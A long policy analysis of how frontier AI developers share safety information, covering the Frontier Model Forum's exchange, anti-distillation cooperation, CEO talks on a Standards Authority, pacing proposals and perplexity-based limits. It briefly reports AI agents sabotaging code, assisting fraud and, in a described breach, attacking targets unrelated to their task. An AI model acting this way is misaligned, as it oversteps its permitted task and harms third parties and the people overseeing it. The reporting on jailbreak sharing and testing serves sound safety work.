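By mid-October 2026, no second joint exercise between frontier developers appears to have become public. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the two companies had come close to one. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, so it would not have closed the main gap left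 in 2025.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays an account that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have explained why. Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests that trade secrets, distillation and legal liability stood in the way.

Competitors can already learn a good deal about the weaknesses of a model on sale by using it as ordinary customers, so trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse testing of such models than they seem, although tests with relaxed safeguards do reveal more. The risk of distillation is not a very convincing reason either, because a safety test needs far fewer exchanges than Anthropic accused Chinese developers of drawing from Claude, and the companies could agree on a limit.

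Liability is a better explanation, because a rival's written warning could count against a company that released the model anyway. Elon Musk has said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". That threat would also make the warning hard to ignore, which is a large part of its value. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because only the companies that join create a record of their faults. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted such a record in 2025, but that was before their models had broken into anyone's systems.

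Musk went further in July 2026, calling for leading developers to review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported that he repeated the call for mutual testing in September. Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Review before release would, however, show competitors a product early and give them a chance to delay it by raising doubts.

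OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their work with independent evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about how mature the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Government institutes also test models, but in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's institute might not receive the two companies' next models.

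Developers can also test a competitor's public models without asking. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It described cases in which models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Such tests can include Chinese developers and others that have never joined a joint exercise. But the testers can only test the version that each developer sells, and the developer has no obligation to respond to the findings.

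## The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives its member companies a more permanent way to share safety information than calls between engineers who happen to know each other or a one-off deal like the one behind the 2025 tests. Members have agreed in advance what kinds of safety information they may exchange and what a recipient may do with it.

### The agreement of March 2025

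Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders wanted a secure channel for safety information from the start, but the first attempts were modest. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers who misused its models, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms. The findings were already public, so the notices mainly kept recipients from overlooking them.

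Experts and lawyers from the Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working out what competitors could safely tell each other in private. All the members signed the resulting voluntary agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A warning about a threat might name a suspected attacker or describe a method of attack. The third is "capabilities of concern", the FMF's name for dangerous capabilities, including a model's capacity to act on its own.

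The FMF chose this narrow scope. It argues that a vague mandate would overwhelm participants with information they cannot use, whereas a narrow one brings together the teams that build the defences. But the narrow scope also excludes many real faults, probably including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models in 2025, such as flattery and false answers.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026:

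| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build up intelligence on attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for example with artificial examples that correct a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests |
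| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance safety research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Inform its internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot misuse, unauthorised access or abnormal behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

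A company can do all nine by itself. The list does not provide for joint action, such as all six members deciding to refuse the same customer, and this matters in the distillation case below. It also does not allow commercial uses, so a member should not use a rival's warning to advertise against that rival or to make its own model more capable in general.

Safety and commercial benefit are hard to separate in practice, though. Suppose one member shares prompts that help a model tell dangerous biology questions from ordinary ones. A recipient that trains on them may block more dangerous requests and also refuse fewer legitimate questions from biologists, so using the information for a permitted purpose can also improve its product.

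### From a new jailbreak to a permitted use

The FMF has not described a real exchange in detail, but its rules show roughly how one should work. For example, an engineer at a member company might find a prompt that gets several companies' models to give detailed help with a biological weapon. This would fit the agreement, because the FMF lists jailbreaks as an example of flaws and biological weapons are among the risks the agreement is meant to address. There would be a much weaker case for sharing a prompt that only made the models swear.

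Her company then decides whether and when to share the prompt, since the agreement apparently leaves both to the sender. The members' lawyers have already agreed on the categories, so the company should not need to negotiate a new contract for each warning. It may still delay the warning for legal review or to fix its own model first.

If the company goes ahead, it uses the FMF's legal and technical infrastructure, which the FMF says keeps exchanges secure and confidential and protects intellectual property. It is unclear whether FMF staff check each item first, whether every member receives it, or whether the sender can stay anonymous. Anonymity would make it less embarrassing to admit a flaw but harder for recipients to ask questions.

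The receiving company's security team can try the prompt on its own models, which counts as a vulnerability assessment. If the prompt works, the team can change the filter that should have caught it and add similar prompts to the tests for future models. It can also search for signs that someone has already used the method. Developers can generate artificial examples based on the jailbreak and train the model to refuse them.

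This is a clear improvement on the informal call, but the recipient still has no published duty to tell the sender what came of the warning.

### What the FMF leaves voluntary or unpublished

*FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's standing page on the scheme, describes the three categories but does not reproduce the agreement. The agreement's text does not appear to be public anywhere else. In written testimony to Congress in June 2026, the FMF's executive director, Meserole (2026), called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" to which all members are party.

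"Voluntary" most likely means that a member may withhold any item. A company could then sign, read everyone else's warnings and contribute nothing. In a group of six, the others might notice and share less, but that would put little pressure on a company that has discovered a dangerous capability in its unreleased model and does not want to discuss it.

The rules on using shared information may be stricter than the rules on sharing it, since a company can be free to withhold information and still be bound to protect what it receives. The FMF has not said what happens to a member that breaks the rules on use. A breach would also be hard to prove. If a recipient's next model improves in a way that a shared document might explain, the recipient can say that its own researchers had the same idea.

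The FMF also has not published the number of warnings, how many members send them, or how quickly recipients respond. Speed matters a great deal for a jailbreak, because attackers may find the same prompt before the recipient acts on the warning. A delay of a few weeks would do much less harm if the information were about a new method of testing models.

### The results claimed in 2026

Almost a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared, among other things, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For instance, a question about how a virus evades the immune system could come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack.

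In May the FMF called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name any model that had become safer or any attack that a warning had helped stop.

The members probably do exchange jailbreaks and test materials. Staff at six competing companies would know if the FMF had invented the exchange, and Meserole was under oath when he told Congress that the channel existed. The work on dual-use prompts could also plausibly have come from such an exchange, because each company sees different borderline requests and can learn from how the others handle them.

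It is unclear how much good this has done. The FMF depends on its members for money and has good reason to present their cooperation well. A "concrete improvement" could be a filter that now stops a dangerous attack at all six companies, or a few extra prompts in one company's tests. The FMF has promised to say more about the dual-use resources during 2026. By 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed new briefs on AI agents, biological tools and multilingual testing, but none whose title announced those resources.

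The usage figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave request would help only partly, because a large number of warnings might include many trivial ones. Meserole told Congress that such channels should prioritize useful signals over volume. The time between a warning and a fix would be more informative, as would a full account of one old case, with the sender's and recipient's names removed if necessary.

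### Cooperation against distillation

More is known about the members' cooperation on distillation than about anything else they have discussed through the FMF, although the accounts do not fully agree. Developers often distil their own models, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the FMF is concerned with "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider copies a model's abilities without permission. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* treats this as a safety problem because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. The FMF published the brief on 23 February 2026, the same day Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Google and OpenAI had made similar disclosures earlier that month.

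On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described an announced plan that included reporting Chinese efforts publicly. That goes further than Bloomberg's report, and the companies do not appear to have announced any such plan.

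Exactly what they shared is not public. Just Security, drawing on the Center for a New American Security, lists what would be useful: details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, patterns in their behaviour, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

Such details are useful because a careful copier can spread its requests across many accounts and developers. If a company opens 1,000 accounts with each of three developers and sends a moderate number of questions from each account, no single account looks very unusual, and each developer sees only a third of the operation. The pattern becomes much easier to see if the developers compare details and find the same networks and hashed prompts.

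Meserole gave the most direct account of the FMF's role when he testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. Representative Vince Fong asked how the United States could avoid depending on Chinese AI. Meserole replied that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered among many companies. He said that, because of antitrust law, the FMF had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said of countering it, "We have not had a conversation" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

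The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026), an official summary of the hearing, quoted an earlier part of the same answer and stopped before these remarks. In the quoted part, Meserole said that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American ones and now took about four to six. He thought distillation was part of the reason. It may well be, but Chinese developers also do their own research, and nobody has shown how much of the change comes from distillation. Just Security cites UK AI Security Institute figures that show a smaller shift in a related gap. On cyber abilities, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind closed ones in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026.

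Meserole's testimony is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because companies can exchange signs of a distillation attempt without deciding together how to respond. The agreement's published terms fit this reading, since fraudulent accounts plausibly count as threats and each recipient is allowed to use a warning to improve its own detection. A joint response might mean cutting off the same reseller or delaying wide access to new models, and none of the nine permitted uses covers either.

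In August, a Just Security article said that American companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation. This is probably right about joint countermeasures but too sweeping if it means that they share nothing, since the same article acknowledges limited cooperation through the FMF. Meserole also wanted the clearer antitrust rules that the article calls for, so he too had reason to stress how much the law held companies back. Still, his admission that FMF members had not even discussed how to counter a threat the FMF considered serious reflected poorly on the FMF.

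There is no public sign that this has changed since June, though the members may have gone further in private. In April the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by early August the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported in September that American developers were still warning about the problem. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration was unsympathetic when AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance.

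Even when the law lets developers share signs of an attack, sharing them may not stop every attack. Martindale points out that a developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model instead of questioning the model itself. A shared list of suspicious accounts will not expose that developer, because it doesn't need to use one. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its Kimi K3. If he is right, whatever the companies shared did not prevent the distillation.

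In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, favoured measures against distillation that also help with other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence. But she warned that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to keep information about risks from governments and the public.

Distillation is a fairly easy test of the exchange because each company wants to stop rivals from copying its models, whatever it thinks about safety. Members shared information about distillation, but this is weak evidence that they would warn each other about a dangerous flaw in their own models.

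### Who is outside

The FMF appears to have the same six members in early December 2026 as in May 2024, so SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are still not members. Just Security noted in August that no start-up or smaller company belonged either.

The FMF said in February that it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this. By 10 September, its list of publications showed no new member and no launch of the trial. It appears to have announced neither since, though a trial could have begun without an announcement.

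Companies outside the FMF can still take part in some safety work. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test SpaceXAI's models before release. The government's testers might find a flaw that an FMF member had already found. But the agreement does not give SpaceXAI access to the members' jailbreaks, and a test before release may miss methods that attackers invent later.

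### The case for a small group and the case against it

The FMF's best argument for a small group is that members will share less if they do not trust the recipients. At present, a warning can reach at most five other companies. With 20 members, it could reach 19, and one careless recipient could leak a working jailbreak. A larger group would also include companies with different products and risks, so more warnings would be irrelevant to any given member.

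Some outsiders could make little use of a warning about a jailbreak anyway. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter the day it hears about a jailbreak. But once it releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot fix the copies people already have, and users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. Many Chinese models are released this way. That is a reason to send their developers fewer jailbreaks, but they could still use a warning about a dangerous capability before they release their next model.

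Distillation further strengthens the case for excluding some companies. A channel that included DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would need to leave out discussion of how to spot copying by those companies.

The main objection to a small group is that attackers can use a non-member's model. If six companies block a method of getting help with a biological weapon, someone can still try it on models from SpaceXAI or a start-up. Smaller developers may also need warnings most, because they have the least to spend on testing. Excluding them helps keep the method secret but leaves some of the public exposed to the same danger.

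The exchange also creates a competitive problem. The FMF's members are established companies, and they get jailbreak collections and test data that new companies have to build for themselves. If the exchange becomes as useful as the FMF hopes, exclusion from it will become a greater disadvantage. Customers might reasonably prefer a supplier that hears about attacks early.

The FMF could keep the collections among its six full members and send an individual warning to any developer whose model has the same serious flaw. Its early notices about Anthropic's jailbreaks worked in a similar way, although they stayed within the membership. Sending an outsider one prompt would reveal much less than sharing the whole collection, and members could leave out details of how they found it. The planned trial with other frontier developers would be a good place to start, and SpaceXAI is the obvious first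 candidate.

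## Talks between company leaders

A chief executive can make offers to a rival that a security engineer cannot, such as delaying the next model or funding a joint institution. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent several weeks discussing such an institution, mostly in private. Earlier exchanges among some of the same people are better documented because they ended in a lawsuit.

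### The exchanges of 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought someone other than Google should develop it first. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, the laboratory Demis Hassabis co-founded. In June 2015 Altman proposed a new laboratory with safety as a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would settle hard questions about its use. Researchers' pay would not depend on what they built. Musk replied that he agreed. These emails later became evidence in Musk's case against OpenAI, the laboratory he and Altman launched in December 2015.

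Musk was also in touch with Hassabis. He had invested in DeepMind, whose founders had gotten Google to promise a board to oversee safety and ethics. The evidence here is weaker because it consists of press accounts and later recollections. These describe only one meeting of the board, held at SpaceX in 2015. Musk attended it, and within months he was backing a competitor.

The assurances did not last. Musk and Altman had started OpenAI because they both feared another powerful laboratory. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019. Its employees came to hold stakes that grow with the company's value. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He and Altman may well have meant what they wrote in 2015, but their plan was only a few lines long, so they could later disagree about what it required.

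### From the G7 lunch to the summer talks

On 17 June 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined the G7 leaders for lunch in Évian, France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) also lists Alexandr Wang of Meta among the guests. A week earlier the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, so the other governments had an immediate reason to want predictable rules.

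The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* printed remarks that its reporter had confirmed. Altman told the governments not to leave their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine" and proposed an international forum to set standards for testing. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Amodei urged democracies not to "splinter". Afterwards Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that the countries and companies had been "coalescing" around a forum, which was his own chief executive's idea, but nobody signed anything. The reports do not show whether the three executives discussed safety among themselves.

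By mid-July all three had published detailed proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Each took an existing regulator as a model.

| | Model | Who would run it | Power over new AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator | An industry-funded body with federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, possibly compulsory later |
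| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog | A US-led international forum | Would certify companies and countries, with access to models and markets as leverage |

All three wanted outside testing before release. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". The leaders therefore had little need to meet privately to learn that they agreed on testing. They still had to settle whether a government should make the final decision, and Amodei and Hassabis disagreed considerably about that.

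The private talks among the three companies probably began in August, since Lehane said on 15 September that they had been going on for several weeks. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information based on unnamed sources, gives a fuller account of how they began. According to those sources, the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

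If this is right, the government had asked the companies to agree first, so they did not start talking simply to keep it out. But the request also let three competitors be the first to influence rules that might later apply to everyone else.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which might outrun people's ability to control the results. The other was his alarm at the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of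 hijacked computers. He asked every company to act as if the breach had been its own.

Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
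2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The order of the steps made sense because a company has little reason to slow down in response to a rival's promise that nobody can check.

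Altman replied on X within hours. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes him as agreeing about pace and promising evaluators the same kind of access, which was specific enough that people could later hold him to it. Musk replied only "Dario is right" and made no promise.

Hassabis's response is much less clear. The Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal named only Altman and Musk as supporters. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial, said that Google DeepMind's leadership had joined them, but did not quote Hassabis. He probably favoured common standards, given his July proposal, but the proposal does not establish that he agreed to slow down.

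President Trump dismissed the danger as "a hoax" on 14 September. Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position since. Altman defended it on 23 September, when he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). AFP's version, published in Digital Journal under the same title (2026), traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions, so only OpenAI had confirmed the work. Its statement still supports The Information's report, based on unnamed sources, that the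 private talks began before Amodei's essay.

Lehane also said that the companies did not need an exemption from antitrust law to work together on safety. Amodei had written three days earlier that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". They may have been referring to different kinds of coordination. Agreeing on how to test a model is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on when to release one. A lawsuit has since accused the companies of agreeing to slow down.

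Critics asked why company leaders should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help such a company keep its lead. But it could also reduce Anthropic's sales, and Amodei asked governments to require everyone to take the first step. Karpf's objection is strongest against the second step, in which competitors would help set the limits on their own progress.

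### The planned Standards Authority

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The name, timetable and details below all come from unnamed sources, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified the report.

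The plan kept Hassabis's FINRA model but dropped the federal oversight he had proposed. This is a large change, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator. FINRA can also fine brokers and expel them from the industry, but Stan found that nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, which could be useful because such promises are often vague. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some for the US government, but some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources.

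The group had also begun discussing who might run the Authority. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. The names in 李's summary included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

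Both possible advisers know a great deal about testing, but either could have a conflict of interest. Barnes runs an organisation that might want certification from the Authority. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, whose work the Authority might duplicate. The field is small, so any well-informed adviser may have similar ties. The Authority would need rules on when advisers must stand aside.

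Membership was another open question. The group did not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, although the standards could apply to their models if the models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the Authority would make it harder for these developers to compete while giving them little say in the rules. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies already belong, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public concern.

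Five days after the report, Trump brought several of the leaders together at the White House for the voluntary accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman as present. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the accord created no legally binding rules.

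The accord covered companies outside the three-way talks, including Meta, but it did not create an organisation that could check on them. As of early December, the Authority does not appear to have launched, and the companies do not appear to have published its rules or named its chief executive. The reported timetable has not run out, so the companies may still be working on it, and nobody has publicly said that they have given up.

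### The proposals of 30 November to 4 December

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

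Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The two views are compatible, because six weeks can set one company back a good deal in a close race and still be only a small part of the time Lifland thinks is necessary. A delay by one company is mainly useful if others respond by delaying too.

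The rest of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) largely addressed lawmakers. Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a way to pace the most advanced models. He reported that Anthropic had been working with embedded evaluators since September.

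The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They reasoned that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before it crossed each limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

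Such a limit needs a metric, and on 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) reported his suggestion the next day in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers look up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next. They repeat this for all *N* tokens in a test text and calculate:

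loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all *N* tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one.

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured this loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies not to cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

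Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. A company can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into a product. It also tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, so a company could tell when it was approaching a limit.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but he had serious objections. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. He also argued that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. He thought this "may be a more dangerous path".

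His comparison of two OpenAI models illustrates the second problem. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from training after the perplexity test. A company could therefore stay just inside a limit on perplexity and still make its model much more capable.

The first problem looks easier to solve. Companies could test all their models on the same secret text and compare their loss per character, because models split text into tokens differently. But somebody would have to keep the text secret and check that each company tested its real model. The two OpenAI proposals named no outside body to do this, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan raised the use of embedded evaluators. Altman had already promised such evaluators access in September, so OpenAI could give them this job without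 setting up a new arrangement.

### Why the leaders wrote in public

The companies had been in private contact since the summer, but they published their most important proposals of the autumn online. One reason is that the leaders were also writing for people outside the companies. Amodei, for example, wanted legislation, which Altman could not provide. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described Amodei's essay as a follow-up to the September call for a slowdown, which had already drawn replies from competitors and the president.

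Amodei also believes that publicity changes what competitors do. In his second essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of Anthropic's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because a rival that ignores a private suggestion from Amodei may still copy a policy that helps him recruit its engineers.

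Lawyers may worry less about an open proposal to lawmakers than about a private understanding between competitors to delay products. A chief executive who breaks a public promise also has to explain why to employees and journalists, while few people would know if a private one were broken.

It is unclear whether private talks shaped the proposals of late November. News reports about the Amodei and OpenAI essays appeared about four hours apart, which could reflect coordination, a quick reaction or chance. No participant appears to have said the companies exchanged drafts. Kaplan's reply suggests the companies had not worked through the perplexity measure together, because the problem of different test code would probably have come up at the first technical meeting. Alternatively, Anthropic may have raised the problem in private and failed to persuade OpenAI.

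If the companies did skip that meeting, they missed a good opportunity to use a private channel. Experts from both sides could have compared measures for a few weeks and then published a joint proposal with the disagreements marked. Instead, readers got a proposal and an objection, though they also got figures from both companies that might otherwise have stayed secret.

### What leaders can achieve and where their talks fall short

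Leaders are good at putting a subject on the agenda. Before September, few people outside the field had heard of embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed them on 12 September, Altman promised to match him the same day, and by his account the White House accord advocated similar steps less than three weeks later. Staff at the two companies could not have drawn attention to the subject so quickly by calling each other. But most of this happened in public, and it is hard to say how much the private talks contributed.

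Leaders can also find out whether a rival is willing to consider an idea before either company commits much to it. OpenAI said in its November essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". That pause and Anthropic's delay are better evidence of willingness than praise for an essay. But each company chose its own pause and decided when to end it, and neither appears to have made its pause depend on what the other did.

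The private talks' most valuable result is perhaps the drafting of an institution. Three competitors with different ideas about government drew up a list of its functions and possible leaders. They had not settled its membership or enforcement powers, which are the parts most likely to require a concession from one of them. Leaders who meet for an hour or reply in a post on X seldom get beyond agreement in principle, which is easier.

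Personal history makes cooperation between the leaders harder. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI before they founded Anthropic, and Musk has fought OpenAI in court. None of the reports about the Authority names SpaceXAI as a founder, although Musk praised both Hassabis's plan and Amodei's essay. Leaders who distrust each other can still agree in public that AI is dangerous, but they are less likely to show each other an unreleased model or to accept a rival company's word that it has stopped training one.

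An understanding between two leaders may also end when one of them leaves. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. A successor would not have been obliged to honour anything he had told Amodei or Hassabis in private, and might not have known about it. The Authority could reduce this problem if it had its own staff, written rules and a budget that no single member could cut off. The companies would have to provide these while the leaders who now favour it are still in charge.

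## Private talks between American and Chinese developers and experts

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and none of the three companies planning the Standards Authority is Chinese. American developers have communicated with China about safety mainly through track-two dialogues, which are unofficial and usually confidential talks between experts or companies of different countries. The big Chinese developers seem to have attended few of them.

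### How a track-two dialogue works

Diplomats call official talks between governments track one. In track two, an outside organisation, ideally one both sides consider neutral, picks the subject and invites people who speak only for themselves. A company researcher can therefore admit, without committing her employer to anything, that nobody in her field knows how to solve a problem. Participants can usually repeat what they heard, but not who said it. Afterwards the organisation often sends a summary or recommendations to the governments, which are free to ignore them. In track 1.5, officials acting in a private capacity join the outside experts.

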